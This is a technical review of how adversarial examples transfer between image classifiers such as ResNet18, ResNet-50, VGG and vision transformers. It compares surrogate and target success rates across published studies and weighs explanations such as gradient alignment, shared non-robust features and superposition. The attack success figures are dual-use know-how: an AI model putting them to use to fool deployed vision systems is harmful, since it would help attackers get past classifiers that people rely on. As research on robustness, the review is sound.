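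The PyTorch and Hugging Face weights for ResNet18 are easy to obtain, but a transfer test between them measures the effect of the training recipe as well as of retraining. To measure retraining alone, an evaluator has to train ResNet18 twice with the same recipe and different random starting weights, as Kurakin and colleagues did with Inception v3. ResNet-34 is the closest relative of ResNet18 because it has the same two-layer blocks, while ResNet-50 and the deeper versions use three-layer blocks.

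Each group should contain at least two targets, since a single network may be unusual. Testing only one group can also hide large differences between attacks. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested many attacks on ten networks of different kinds, using 5,000 images that all ten classified correctly. One attack, GAPF, trains a second network to generate the perturbations. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, it fooled VGG-19 on 93.8% of images but the vision transformer ViT-B on only 14.2%. An iterative attack that combined several existing techniques did slightly worse on VGG-19, at 92.9%, but much better on ViT-B, at 50.5%.

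Targets may also need images of different sizes. Su and colleagues found that resizing an adversarial example could greatly reduce transfer, so they cropped examples that were too large and added a white border to those that were too small. Li and colleagues instead used each target's standard preprocessing, reasoning that a deployed network would have it. With I-FGSM from ResNet-50, this raised the targets' average accuracy from 86.16% to 87.79%. Either method is defensible, but all targets with the same input size should get the same one.

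### ResNet18 as the surrogate

Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, used ResNet18 as a surrogate on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, they trained ResNet18 and three targets, SENet18, DenseNet121 and GoogLeNet, with the same published code and settings, so differences between the targets should come mainly from their architectures. SENet18 is an 18-layer residual network with added modules that adjust the strength of each channel.

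The paper reports accuracy after a 20-step MI-FGSM attack. The table converts this to an estimated clean-corrected rate, as it does for Lin and Long's figures.

| Target | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after attack from ResNet18 | Clean-corrected rate | Rate in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENet18 | 94.6% | 33.8% | 64% | 67% |
| DenseNet121 | 95.6% | 35.1% | 63% | 64% |
| GoogLeNet | 94.9% | 45.1% | 52% | 53% |

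Adversarial examples made on ResNet18 fooled the other three networks about as often as examples made on those networks fooled ResNet18. GoogLeNet, whose parallel branches make it the least similar to ResNet18, was the hardest to fool. But SENet18 was hardly more vulnerable than DenseNet121, although SENet18's design is much closer to ResNet18's.

The main text gives no perturbation budget for these runs. The step size was 0.002. If that is on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, twenty steps could change a pixel by at most 0.04, or about 10/255.

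Huang and colleagues also tested their own method, which adjusts an existing example so that it disturbs one of the surrogate's hidden layers more strongly. The method raised the clean-corrected rate to about 68% on SENet18 and DenseNet121 and to 60% on GoogLeNet. The rate rose most on GoogLeNet, the hardest target, by about 8 points compared with 3 to 5 on the others.

On ImageNet, they attacked 50,000 images, with DenseNet121, SqueezeNet and AlexNet as targets. Their method again improved on I-FGSM, but the main text presents the ResNet18 results as a graph of accuracies that does not correct for the targets' error rates on unattacked images, which are about 43% for AlexNet and 25% for DenseNet121. Lin and Long's figures are easier to use for a basic attack from ResNet18 on ImageNet.

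Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report the most useful ResNet18 results for transformers in *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability*. Their attack, L2T, alters the image in varying ways while computing the gradient. They used a budget of 16/255, ten steps and 1,000 images that the networks classified correctly. Examples made on ResNet18 fooled ViT on 63.7% of images, PiT on 71.1%, Swin on 86.0% and Visformer on 86.6%. They fooled the five other convolutional networks on 96.9% to 99.6% of images.

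Examples made on ResNet18 can therefore fool transformers despite the network's small size and simple design, but these figures do not measure what a basic attack would achieve. When Zhu and colleagues chose the alterations at random, the average rate at which ResNet18's examples fooled ten networks, including ResNet18 itself, fell from 90.0% to about 52%.

### ResNet-50 as the nearest well-tested relative

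The benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues tests basic and strong attacks on the same targets, but with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. It also includes L2T, with the same budget and number of steps as in the ResNet18 test, so the two surrogates can be compared. OPS is the benchmark's strongest single-surrogate attack.

| Target | MI-FGSM from ResNet-50 | L2T from ResNet-50 | L2T from ResNet18 | OPS from ResNet-50 |
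|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57.9% | 95.1% | not tested | 98.8% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 53.4% | 94.2% | not tested | 98.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 37.4% | 90.7% | at least 96.9% | 98.7% |
| Swin | 28.1% | 86.4% | 86.0% | 96.3% |
| Visformer | 26.2% | 88.0% | 86.6% | 97.1% |
| PiT | 22.5% | 80.6% | 71.1% | 95.3% |
| ViT | 14.5% | 63.2% | 63.7% | 90.6% |

The two L2T columns are close on three of the four targets that use attention, and ViT is the hardest target in both. The ResNet18 examples fooled PiT less often than the ResNet-50 examples did, but they fooled Inception-v3 at least six points more often. Differences of a few points mean little, because the studies used different images and the ResNet-50 figures count images that the targets misclassify even without an attack. Still, there is no sign that ResNet18 is generally the weaker surrogate. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, L2T averaged 91.9%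 with ResNet-101 as the surrogate, about two points more than with ResNet18.

The order of the targets under MI-FGSM therefore probably holds for ResNet18 too, with older convolutional networks fooled most often and ViT least often. The exact rates are less likely to hold, because the two surrogates were compared under one strong attack, and the difference between them may not be the same under a weak one.

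Clean errors matter most for the MI-FGSM column. ViT misclassified only 7.5% of the I-FGSM examples in the same benchmark, so its clean error was probably no higher than that. Its clean-corrected rate for MI-FGSM would then be between about 8% and 14.5%. VGG-16's lowest error rate under any attack from ResNet-50 is 35.1%, so its clean error could be much higher than ViT's, and its clean-corrected rate could be anywhere from 35% to 57.9%. In the worst case, the 43-point gap between the two networks would shrink to about 20 points.

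At a smaller budget, basic attacks rarely fool transformers. *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that I-FGSM examples made on ResNet-50 at 8/255 fooled four transformers at rates of 3.6% to 5.9%. The paper's own method, which retrains the surrogate, raised the rates to 21.7–43.5%.

The highest and lowest of those improved rates belong to DeiT-B and ViT-B, which have the same architecture. Differences in training can therefore change a target's vulnerability by more than 20 points, so a result for one ViT-like network does not generalize to all transformers.

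### Where the family rule holds

If similar networks share failures, examples should transfer best within a family, and Su and colleagues found strong support for this in tests of 18 networks. With I-FGSM, transfer rates were close to 100% between networks of different depths within the ResNet, DenseNet and VGG families, and often much lower between families. They suggested that an attacker could identify a hidden network's family by checking which family's examples fool it most often.

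These results used a very large budget, about 77/255, but the same pattern appears among ResNets at 16/255. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested GI-MI, a variant of MI-FGSM, among other attacks. GI-MI examples made on ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-101 99.0% of the time, but fooled DenseNet-121, VGG-19 and three Inception-type networks only 45.1% to 81.3% of the time.

Examples made on Inception-v3 did not show the large within-family advantage seen among ResNets. GI-MI examples fooled Inception-v4 66.4% of the time, slightly less often than they fooled ResNet-50 (67.5%) or VGG-19 (67.6%). Inception-v4 is the most accurate of these three targets, so errors on clean images may hide a small advantage within the family. Inception-v4 is also much deeper than Inception-v3 and has different blocks, so networks in the same family can differ considerably.

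Adversarial examples made on ResNet18 may also transfer less well to deeper ResNets than examples made on ResNet-50 transfer to ResNet-101. In the clean-corrected estimates from Lin and Long's figures, the transfer rate to VGG-11, which is not a ResNet, fell between the rates for ResNet-34 and ResNet-101. The estimates are too uncertain to establish the order, but they do not support assuming that all ResNets are equally easy to fool.

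### VGG as a surrogate and as a target

VGG networks were the best surrogates in the study by Su and colleagues. Examples made on VGG-16 and VGG-19 transferred well to all the other networks under every attack tested. Inception-v2's examples did not transfer well to VGG, although VGG-16's examples often fooled Inception-v2. Similarity alone cannot explain the difference, because two networks are equally similar in both directions.

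Later tests do not confirm that VGG is the best network for making transferable examples. Li and colleagues made examples on each of their ten networks and tested them on the other nine, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. With their strongest combination of existing techniques, examples made on ResNet-50 fooled the other networks 64.3% of the time on average, compared with 51.7% for examples made on VGG-19.

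ResNet-50 would still lead VGG-19 if both averages covered the same targets. They differ slightly because neither surrogate is tested on itself. Even if ResNet-50's examples fooled VGG-19 every time and VGG-19's never fooled ResNet-50, removing those two results would leave ResNet-50 with an average of 59.8% on the eight shared targets and VGG-19 with at most 58.1%. ResNet-50 also did better than VGG-19 in Wang, Gao and Xu's tests with MI-FGSM and DI-FGSM, at both 8/255 and 16/255.

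The choice of targets may explain some of the disagreement. Su and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, most of them older designs, and used very large budgets in their I-FGSM tests. Half of the networks Li and colleagues tested were transformers or MLP-Mixer. Their VGG-19 also had batch normalisation, which the original design lacks. VGG may still be a good surrogate for older convolutional networks, but its advantage does not seem to extend to newer targets.

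VGG is also an unusually easy target, even for examples made on a transformer. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, TGR, an attack designed for transformer surrogates, fooled VGG-16 on 80.3% of images when the surrogate was ViT. It fooled PiT, another transformer, on only 61.3%. VGG-16's higher clean error does not explain the difference. Even if that error were 35.1%, VGG-16's rate after correcting for it would be about 70%, still above PiT's uncorrected rate.

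### Transformers against convolutional networks

Examples made on transformers often fool convolutional networks more easily than the reverse. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested both directions at a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table shows results for GI-MI and two stronger attacks, PGN and their own AFA.

| Direction | GI-MI | PGN | AFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 to ViT | 20.4% | 50.7% | 56.7% |
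| ViT to Inception-v3 | 66.6% | 79.8% | 84.1% |
| ResNet-101 to ViT | 19.6% | 50.8% | 55.1% |
| ViT to ResNet-101 | 75.6% | 84.4% | 88.2% |

These rates include clean errors, which are probably higher for Inception-v3 than for ViT. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, which used the same public set of images, Inception-v3 misclassified 17.7% of I-FGSM examples. Even if its clean error were that high here, the transfer rate from ViT to Inception-v3 under GI-MI would be about 59% after correcting for it, almost 40 points above the rate from Inception-v3 to ViT.

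The asymmetry is smaller in the tests by Li and colleagues, where every network classified every unaltered image correctly, so clean errors do not affect the results. They combined their strongest set of techniques with SGM, which draws more of the gradient from the surrogate's skip connections, and used a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Target | From ResNet-50 | From ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 97.3% | 71.7% |
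| Inception-v3 | 92.1% | 63.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 71.5% | 66.3% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 70.6% | 62.8% |
| BEiT-B | 63.2% | 84.4% |
| MLP-Mixer | 61.3% | 74.1% |
| DeiT-B | 52.4% | 71.2% |
| Swin-B | 52.3% | 76.7% |
| ResNet-50 | – | 70.0% |
| ViT-B | 51.7% | – |

ViT-B's examples fooled ResNet-50 70.0% of the time, while ResNet-50's examples fooled ViT-B 51.7% of the time. But ResNet-50's examples were more effective than ViT-B's on all four other convolutional networks, and much more so on the two older ones. ResNet-50 would therefore be the better surrogate for attacking an unknown convolutional network, while ViT-B gives more even results across the whole set.

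Two rows are also evidence against a simple division into convolutional networks and transformers. ResNet-50's examples fooled ConvNeXt-B and EfficientNetV2-M, both recent convolutional networks, at rates about midway between those for VGG-19 and ViT-B. ViT-B's examples fooled DeiT-B, which has the same architecture as ViT-B, no more often than they fooled VGG-19.

Other results do fit the idea that networks which process patches share weaknesses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that GI-MI examples made on ViT fooled ResMLP 96.7% of the time, compared with 69.3% for examples made on Swin and at most 35.6% for those made on four convolutional networks. ResMLP has no attention, so the way these networks divide the image into patches may matter as much as attention does.

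The advantage of transformer surrogates also depends on the attack. With plain I-FGSM, Li and colleagues measured average success rates of 9.7% for examples made on ViT-B and 12.2% for those made on ResNet-50. With their stronger combination, the averages were 67.3% for ViT-B and 64.3% for ResNet-50. Among the nine surrogates for which Zhu and colleagues list L2T results, the hybrid Visformer had the highest average success rate, 96.2%, but the ranking could be different with a basic attack.

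### How much of the gap comes from the attack

With MI-FGSM examples made on ResNet-50, VGG-16's error rate was 43.4 percentage points higher than ViT's. OPS, a better attack, reduced that gap by about four-fifths, to 8.2 points. ViT's resistance to MI-FGSM is therefore weak evidence that it would resist an attacker who uses a better method.

Percentage points can be misleading near 100%, though, because VGG-16's rate had almost no room left to rise. Odds avoid this problem by dividing the number of examples that fool a target by the number that do not.

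| Attack | Odds for VGG-16 | Odds for ViT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.9 / 42.1 = 1.4 | 14.5 / 85.5 = 0.17 | 8 |
| L2T | 95.1 / 4.9 = 19 | 63.2 / 36.8 = 1.7 | 11 |
| OPS | 98.8 / 1.2 = 82 | 90.6 / 9.4 = 9.6 | 9 |

The ratio hardly changes. The stronger attacks seem to make both networks more vulnerable by a similar factor, and leave ViT harder to fool than VGG-16. Subtracting the largest plausible clean errors lowers the ratio to about 7 for MI-FGSM and 6 for OPS, so these errors do not explain the result. Only 12 of the 1,000 OPS examples failed to fool VGG-16, so sampling error alone could put the OPS ratio between about 5 and 16.

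The 90.6% is useful for estimating how many attacked images a ViT would get wrong, while the odds are better for comparing architectures. The odds suggest that the difference between these two networks is real and persists when the attack changes, though it may come partly from how each network was trained.

Adding more convolutional surrogates improves transfer to ViT much less than improving the attack does. Wang, Ge and colleagues also used a basic method to attack ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 jointly. This raised the rate on ViT from 14.5% to 32.2%, far below the rate OPS achieved with ResNet-50 alone.

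The OPS results apply only to a budget of 16/255. At 8/255, Li and colleagues still found a gap of almost 46 points between VGG-19 and ViT-B with the strong attack they ran from ResNet-50. That attack was not OPS, so the remaining gap could be due to the smaller budget or to the attack being weaker than OPS. Running MI-FGSM and OPS from ResNet18 at both budgets, on images that every target classifies correctly, would separate the effect of the budget from the effect of the attack.

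## Why architectural similarity matters

Researchers have proposed several reasons why networks with similar designs tend to share weaknesses. The networks may have gradients that point the same way, learn the same patterns from the data, share structural parts such as skip connections, or have decision boundaries that lie close together. These explanations overlap, since two networks that learn the same patterns will probably also have partly aligned gradients. Much of the evidence is correlational or comes from small networks.

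### Gradient alignment

If the gradients of two networks point in similar directions, a change that raises the surrogate's loss also raises the target's. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity:

cosine = (gₛ · gₜ) / (‖gₛ‖₂ · ‖gₜ‖₂)

Here gₛ and gₜ are the loss gradients of the surrogate and the target for the same image. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

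In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived why the cosine should matter. Their argument is the L2 version of the linear estimate of the target's margin, with the cosine replacing the weighted sign agreement. For a small L2 budget ε, a direct attack raises the target's loss by about ε · ‖gₜ‖₂ and a transferred attack raises it by about that amount times the cosine, so the cosine is the share of the direct attack's effect that remains after transfer.

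They tested this on classifiers that told handwritten eights from nines, training surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 images. Surrogate-target pairs with a higher cosine had more similar perturbations, and the effect of the transferred attack was closer to that of attacking the target directly. Both correlations were statistically significant. A second test, on Android malware, gave the same main results.

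Liu and colleagues measured the cosine on ImageNet networks and got values close to zero. But their appendix gives transfer rates for small and large perturbations, and alignment predicts the rates for one size much better than for the other. The table averages their results for examples made on three ResNets.

| Target | Average cosine | Fooled, small perturbation | Fooled, large perturbation | Errors under random noise |
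|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another ResNet | 0.03 | 12% | 81% | 18% |
| VGG-16 | 0.02 | 7% | 80% | 26% |
| GoogLeNet | 0.01 | 2% | 86% | 33% |

The small perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about 1.2 on the 0–255 scale, and the large perturbations and the noise had a size of about 23. With small perturbations, the adversarial examples transfer better to models whose gradients have a higher cosine similarity to ResNet18's. With large perturbations, they transfer best to GoogLeNet, although its gradients are the least aligned with ResNet18's, perhaps because it is also the most sensitive to noise.

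Even the small cosines are probably not due to chance, since two random directions would typically have a cosine within about 0.003 of zero. Chance values could be somewhat larger for real gradients, because their neighbouring entries are correlated.

The main weakness of this explanation is that the gradients' cosine at the clean image implies less transfer than was observed. With a cosine of 0.01, a transferred attack should need about 100 times the perturbation of a direct one. The small perturbations fooled the surrogate every time, but perturbations only 19 times larger were enough to fool GoogLeNet on 86% of images. General damage to the image explains some of this transfer. The gradients may also align better further from the clean image, where an iterative attack takes most of its steps.

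Alignment also doesn't explain why the gradients agree. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found almost no similarity in adversarial sensitivity between ordinary classifiers, but consistent similarity between robustly trained ones, even those with different architectures. Training can evidently produce alignment between models that don't share an architecture.

### Surrogate complexity and loss variance

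Demontis and colleagues identified two further influences on transfer. One is the size of the target's gradient, ‖gₜ‖₂, which affects every attack on that target regardless of the surrogate. The other is how much the surrogate's loss at a given image varies when the model is retrained on different data of the same kind, which they measured as the variance across ten training sets. When this variance is high, an attack is more likely to overfit to the surrogate.

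They trained each type of classifier with strong and weak regularisation to vary its complexity. Strong regularisation penalises large weights or otherwise restricts the model, which usually makes its output change more smoothly. The strongly regularised surrogates had less variable losses and produced examples that transferred better on average, even when trained on a fifth of the surrogate data. As targets, the same models were harder to fool because their gradients were smaller.

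Demontis and colleagues tested neural networks with two hidden layers of 50 or 200 units and varied regularisation, not depth, so their study does not support the conclusion that ResNet18 should be a better surrogate than ResNet-152 because it is smaller. They also warn against comparing complexity between different learning algorithms. In the L2T tests by Zhu and colleagues, ResNet-101 did slightly better than ResNet18.

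### Shared predictive features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace transfer to the data. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

A feature is robust if it stays useful when an attacker changes each image within the budget to make the feature as misleading as possible. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images but not under attack. Training rewards a network for using any useful feature, so different networks trained on similar data should learn many of the same non-robust ones. An attack that reverses these features in one network would then mislead the others.

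Their main experiment tested whether adversarial perturbations contain patterns that help with real images:

1. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
2. They altered each training image until the network predicted the next class on the list. A cat, for instance, became a "deer".
3. They relabelled the image with that wrong class, so the altered cat now had the label "deer".
4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

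Every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person, but the new network classified 43.7% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It had learned to recognise real deer from perturbations added to cats. Accuracy rose to 63.3% when Ilyas and colleagues chose the wrong classes at random, but was only 5.8% when they built the cat-to-deer set with a robustly trained network.

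They then connected this to transfer by training five architectures on the altered images from ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinary network of that architecture. The same relation held for targeted attacks. This would explain why architecture matters even if the features come from the data, because some architectures learn a given feature more easily than others.

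Five architectures is a small sample for a correlation, and some other aspect of their design could affect both quantities. Still, patterns specific to ResNet-50 would not help a new network recognise real images, so at least some of the patterns in the perturbations must also exist in the data.

### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that fool one ResNet18 and almost no other. He trained a target ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and ten more from different random initializations. The attack was designed to make the target predict a chosen wrong class while the other ten still predicted the true class. He then tested the examples on a newly trained ResNet18 not used in the attack, and counted an example as transferring only if this network predicted the chosen class.

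| Attack | Budget | Fooled the original ResNet18 | Fooled a new ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | L∞, 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's attack | L∞, 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary PGD | L2, 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's attack | L2, 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

Sharing an architecture and training data is therefore not enough to make adversarial examples transfer. Ordinary PGD examples transferred far better, but even the L∞ ones failed on the new network almost half the time. The L2 ones transferred more often, perhaps partly because their perturbations were larger. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 norm of at most 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image.

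Nakkiran also repeated the relabelling experiment with his L∞ examples, which did not transfer. A network trained on them learned nothing useful about the true classes. It classified only 2.5% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 23.7% after training on PGD examples. It learned to match the visible content to the new labels instead, and so labelled 75.9% of ordinary images with the class after the true one on the list.

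In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples exploit flaws in a single network. They had claimed only that non-robust features cause some adversarial examples, and they point out that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between those features and transfer. I think they are right, because attacks that contain useful patterns transfer, while an attack designed to avoid what the networks share lacks those patterns and does not transfer.

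All twelve networks had the same data and design, so the experiment cannot show which of the two explains why they share these patterns. Testing the same examples on a VGG or a transformer would not answer this either, because the examples would probably fail there too. A better test would replace the ten extra ResNet18s with ten networks of other architectures. If the resulting examples still fooled new ResNet18s, the ResNet18s would have to share weaknesses specific to their design.

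Later work complicates the idea that non-robust features are a property of the data alone. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that these features were of little use in self-supervised learning, where a network trains without class labels. They describe the features as shortcuts tied to a particular way of training. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones, which would make the two kinds less distinct.

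### Features in superposition

Researchers have recently looked for the cause in how networks store features. A layer with 512 outputs can represent more than 512 features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. ResNet18's final representation has 512 dimensions, which the network uses to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes.

Overlap creates interference. Let vᵢ be the direction for feature i and aᵢ its strength in an image. If each direction has length 1, reading off feature j gives

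aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

On ordinary images, few features are active at once, so their overlaps add little to the reading. An attacker can activate many features, and these small contributions then add up. A hundred features, each with a strength of 0.2 and an overlap of 0.05, together add 100 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 1 to the reading, as much as a feature that is really present at strength 1.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, argue that networks trained on similar data arrange their features in similar ways, so attacks that exploit interference between those features transfer from one network to another. They trained small synthetic networks in which they could calculate the best attack from how the features overlapped. The attacks PGD found had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with the calculated ones. Transfer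 between the synthetic networks rose from 5% to 98% as their arrangements of features became more alike.

That relation is much stronger than any measured between photograph classifiers, but the synthetic networks had only two linear layers and performed a simple invented task. Stevinson and colleagues also tested vision transformers and found that attacks followed the predicted geometry. They claim that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but accept that other causes exist.

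In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. They studied ImageNet networks that they identify as ResNet18, trained to withstand attacks of different sizes. To estimate superposition, they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's output from a small number of active features. More robust networks were easier to rebuild, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. This is only indirect evidence about vulnerability, and it does not test transfer. The layer widths they list, from 256 to 2,048, match those of ResNet-50, so it is unclear which network they used.

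*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that attacks on internal representations transferred between language models that were fine-tuned from the same starting model and had closely aligned representations.

### Skip connections, patches and spatial frequencies

Other explanations focus on specific parts of an architecture. A residual block outputs x + F(x), so its derivative is 1 + F′(x). The 1 comes from the skip connection and F′(x) from the block's layers. Multiplying out the derivatives of ResNet18's eight blocks gives 2⁸ = 256 terms, each corresponding to a different route through the network. Some routes use mostly skip connections, and others pass through most of the layers.

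The SGM method in the results above comes from *Skip Connections Matter* (Wu et al., 2020). When attacking residual networks, it reduces the share of the gradient that comes through the layers rather than the skip connections. The resulting examples transferred better, plausibly because the routes through many layers depend more on the surrogate's particular weights.

The finding concerns what makes a good surrogate, though, and helps less to explain why similar networks share weaknesses. Shared skip connections cannot explain why examples made on ResNets easily fool VGG networks, which have none, while vision transformers, which have them, are among the hardest targets.

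How a network processes its input may matter more. ResNet18 begins with a filter 7 pixels wide that moves across the image 2 pixels at a time, so the areas it covers overlap. A typical ViT cuts a 224 by 224 image into 196 separate patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A perturbation that exploits overlapping filters may have less effect on a ViT, which can then use attention to combine patches from anywhere in the image.

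Convolutional networks and transformers may also respond to different spatial frequencies. High frequencies are fine detail, such as alternating light and dark pixels, and low frequencies are gradual changes across a larger area. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which attention tended to smooth out fine detail and convolution tended to emphasise it. If so, fine-grained perturbations made on ResNet18 would lose some of their effect in a transformer.

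The paper's own results give little support to the idea that frequency is the main reason for the differences between architectures. The paper compared ordinary PGD with a version restricted to low frequencies on eight networks, and both attacks gave similar results about which networks were alike. If frequency were the main reason, removing the high frequencies should have changed those results considerably. The comparison does not rule out a smaller effect on particular pairs, such as ResNet18 and ViT.

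### Shared directions near the decision boundary

A gradient describes a network at one point, but an attack must cross a decision boundary some distance away. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr and colleagues (2017) therefore looked for many perpendicular directions in which an image could cross the boundary. Together these directions form an adversarial subspace, and combinations of them also produce adversarial examples. According to a summary by Ilyas and colleagues, Tramèr and colleagues found that the subspaces of different models overlapped considerably and identified this overlap as a source of transfer.

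A large overlap makes transfer less dependent on finding one exact direction. It could also help explain why Liu and colleagues found nearly perpendicular gradients but closely aligned decision boundaries. The steepest direction can differ between two networks, but a large enough move in either direction can still make both fail.

Liu and colleagues mapped the networks' decision boundaries by moving a picture of an anemone fish along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction. In each direction, all five networks began to misclassify the fish at similar distances, which were much shorter along the gradient. Moving the opposite way along the gradient, which should at first make the correct answer more likely, also reached the boundary sooner than the random direction did. Inside the region that VGG-16 classified correctly, there was a small hole where it misclassified the picture and the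 other networks did not. A small perturbation that landed in this hole would fool only VGG-16.

Their evidence from wrong labels covers more images. When two networks both misclassified an example made on VGG-16, they gave the same wrong label between 13% and 40% of the time, out of 999 possible wrong labels. The rate was 29% to 40% between ResNets and 13% to 20% between GoogLeNet and the other networks. The networks' tendency to give some wrong labels often, such as "jigsaw puzzle", explains little of this agreement. Based on each network's five most common wrong labels, it would produce only about 2% agreement by chance.

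The boundary maps show a single image in two of roughly 150,000 dimensions, so they may not be typical. Boundary distances are also hard to measure on large networks. Hwang and colleagues tried Tramèr and colleagues' method on ImageNet networks and reported that it often failed to converge. Like gradient alignment, a shared boundary describes what two networks have in common but not why. The features explanation does give a cause, because networks that rely on the same patterns would tend to have similar boundaries.

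### Using transfer to measure similarity

Hwang and colleagues turned the problem around and used transfer itself to measure how similar two networks are. For networks A and B, they took the images that both classified correctly, made PGD examples on each network and tested them on the other. Their score is the natural logarithm of the average transfer rate in the two directions, in per cent:

SAT(A, B) = ln( average of the A-to-B and B-to-A transfer rates )

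A small minimum value avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The highest possible score is ln 100, or about 4.6. Averaging the two directions makes the score the same for both networks but hides the asymmetries that other studies found.

They applied the score to 69 ImageNet networks with a budget of 8/255, 50 steps and 5,000 images. All the networks had accuracies between 79% and 83%, which largely rules out accuracy as an explanation for the differences. They then described each network by 13 design choices and trained a regression model to predict how similar two networks are from the differences in their designs.

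The type of network, such as convolutional or transformer, affected transfer most. The design of the first layer, or stem, mattered about as much as the activation functions, the normalisation layers or the presence of attention. Forms of convolution that need less computation made little difference.

Grouping the networks by similarity also reproduced some of the exceptions in the transfer results. ResMLP-S24 has no attention but fell in the same group as DeiT and a small ViT, which use the same 16-pixel patches. ConvNeXt-T is purely convolutional but was grouped with Swin-T and other networks that begin with 4-pixel patches. Most of the ResNets formed their own group.

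These results suggest that the input layer matters, but they do not isolate its effect, because networks that share one design choice tend to share others. ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T, for example, both split the image into patches, and they also use the same normalisation and activation function. A regression on 69 networks can't reliably separate choices that nearly always occur together.

### Whether the explanation is circular

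Explaining transfer by the similarity of two networks is circular if transfer is the only evidence that they are similar. Hwang and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they took the 13 design choices from descriptions of the networks, not from attacks. Their finding that these choices predict transfer is therefore a real result, though the similarity score alone doesn't explain why examples transfer.

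Hwang and colleagues also tested the similarity score against how much two networks gain from averaging their outputs. Averaging should correct more errors when the networks make different mistakes. Across 2,346 pairs, less similar networks did gain more, with a correlation of −0.32. They call this strong, but it means that similarity accounts for only about 10% of the variation in the gain.

Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to measure the similarity between networks without attacking them. CKA measures how similar a layer's responses are for each pair of images, then compares that pattern with the one from a layer in another network. Scores for their convolutional networks ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57. The most similar pair was SqueezeNet and MNASNet, which have quite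 different components, so networks can have similar representations without having similar designs.

Klause and Bunzel report that a decision-tree model predicted transfer rates with over 90% accuracy for black-box and Carlini–Wagner attacks. They found that results varied between subsets of the data, and say more research is needed before generalising from them. If the model's predictions hold up on networks it has not seen, that would be good evidence that similarity explains transfer without circularity.

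### Separating architecture from training

Networks with different architectures usually also differ in their training. Hwang and colleagues measured the effect of training by comparing networks with the same architecture. The last column below gives approximate transfer rates converted from their scores. The true average rates would be somewhat higher, because the scores average logarithms, which gives more weight to low rates.

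| Networks compared | Average score | Approximate transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, different starting weights | 4.23 | 69% |
| ResNet-50, different learning rates and similar settings | 4.05 | 57% |
| ResNet-50, different training recipes | 3.27 | 26% |
| ViT-S, different starting weights | 4.21 | 67% |
| ViT-S, different training recipes | 3.44 | 31% |
| All 69 architectures | 2.73 | 15% |

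Differences in training could account for much of the apparent effect of architecture. Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than training because the 69 architectures have the lowest score, but they acknowledge that those networks also differ in training. Changing only the training recipe lowered the transfer rate between ResNet-50s from 69% to 26%, and the rate between different architectures was a further 11 points lower.

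The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of training. Some of the ResNet-50s learned from a billion extra images, and some of the ViT-S networks learned without labels. Hwang and colleagues excluded networks with extra training data from the main set of 69, so training probably varied less there. The table can't show how much of the remaining difference is due to architecture.

How much architectural similarity matters may also depend on the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* compared two attacks on networks that detect faked images. Transfer depended more on whether the detectors shared a backbone (the main network that processes the image) for one attack, and more on shared pretraining and training data for the other.

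A further complication is that some networks are easy targets for every surrogate, and some surrogates work well against every target. An evaluator can cancel both effects by comparing two kinds of network, A and B, in all four combinations. Let t(A→B′) be the transfer rate from a network of kind A to a different network of kind B:

match effect = ½ · [ t(A→A′) − t(B→A′) + t(B→B′) − t(A→B′) ]

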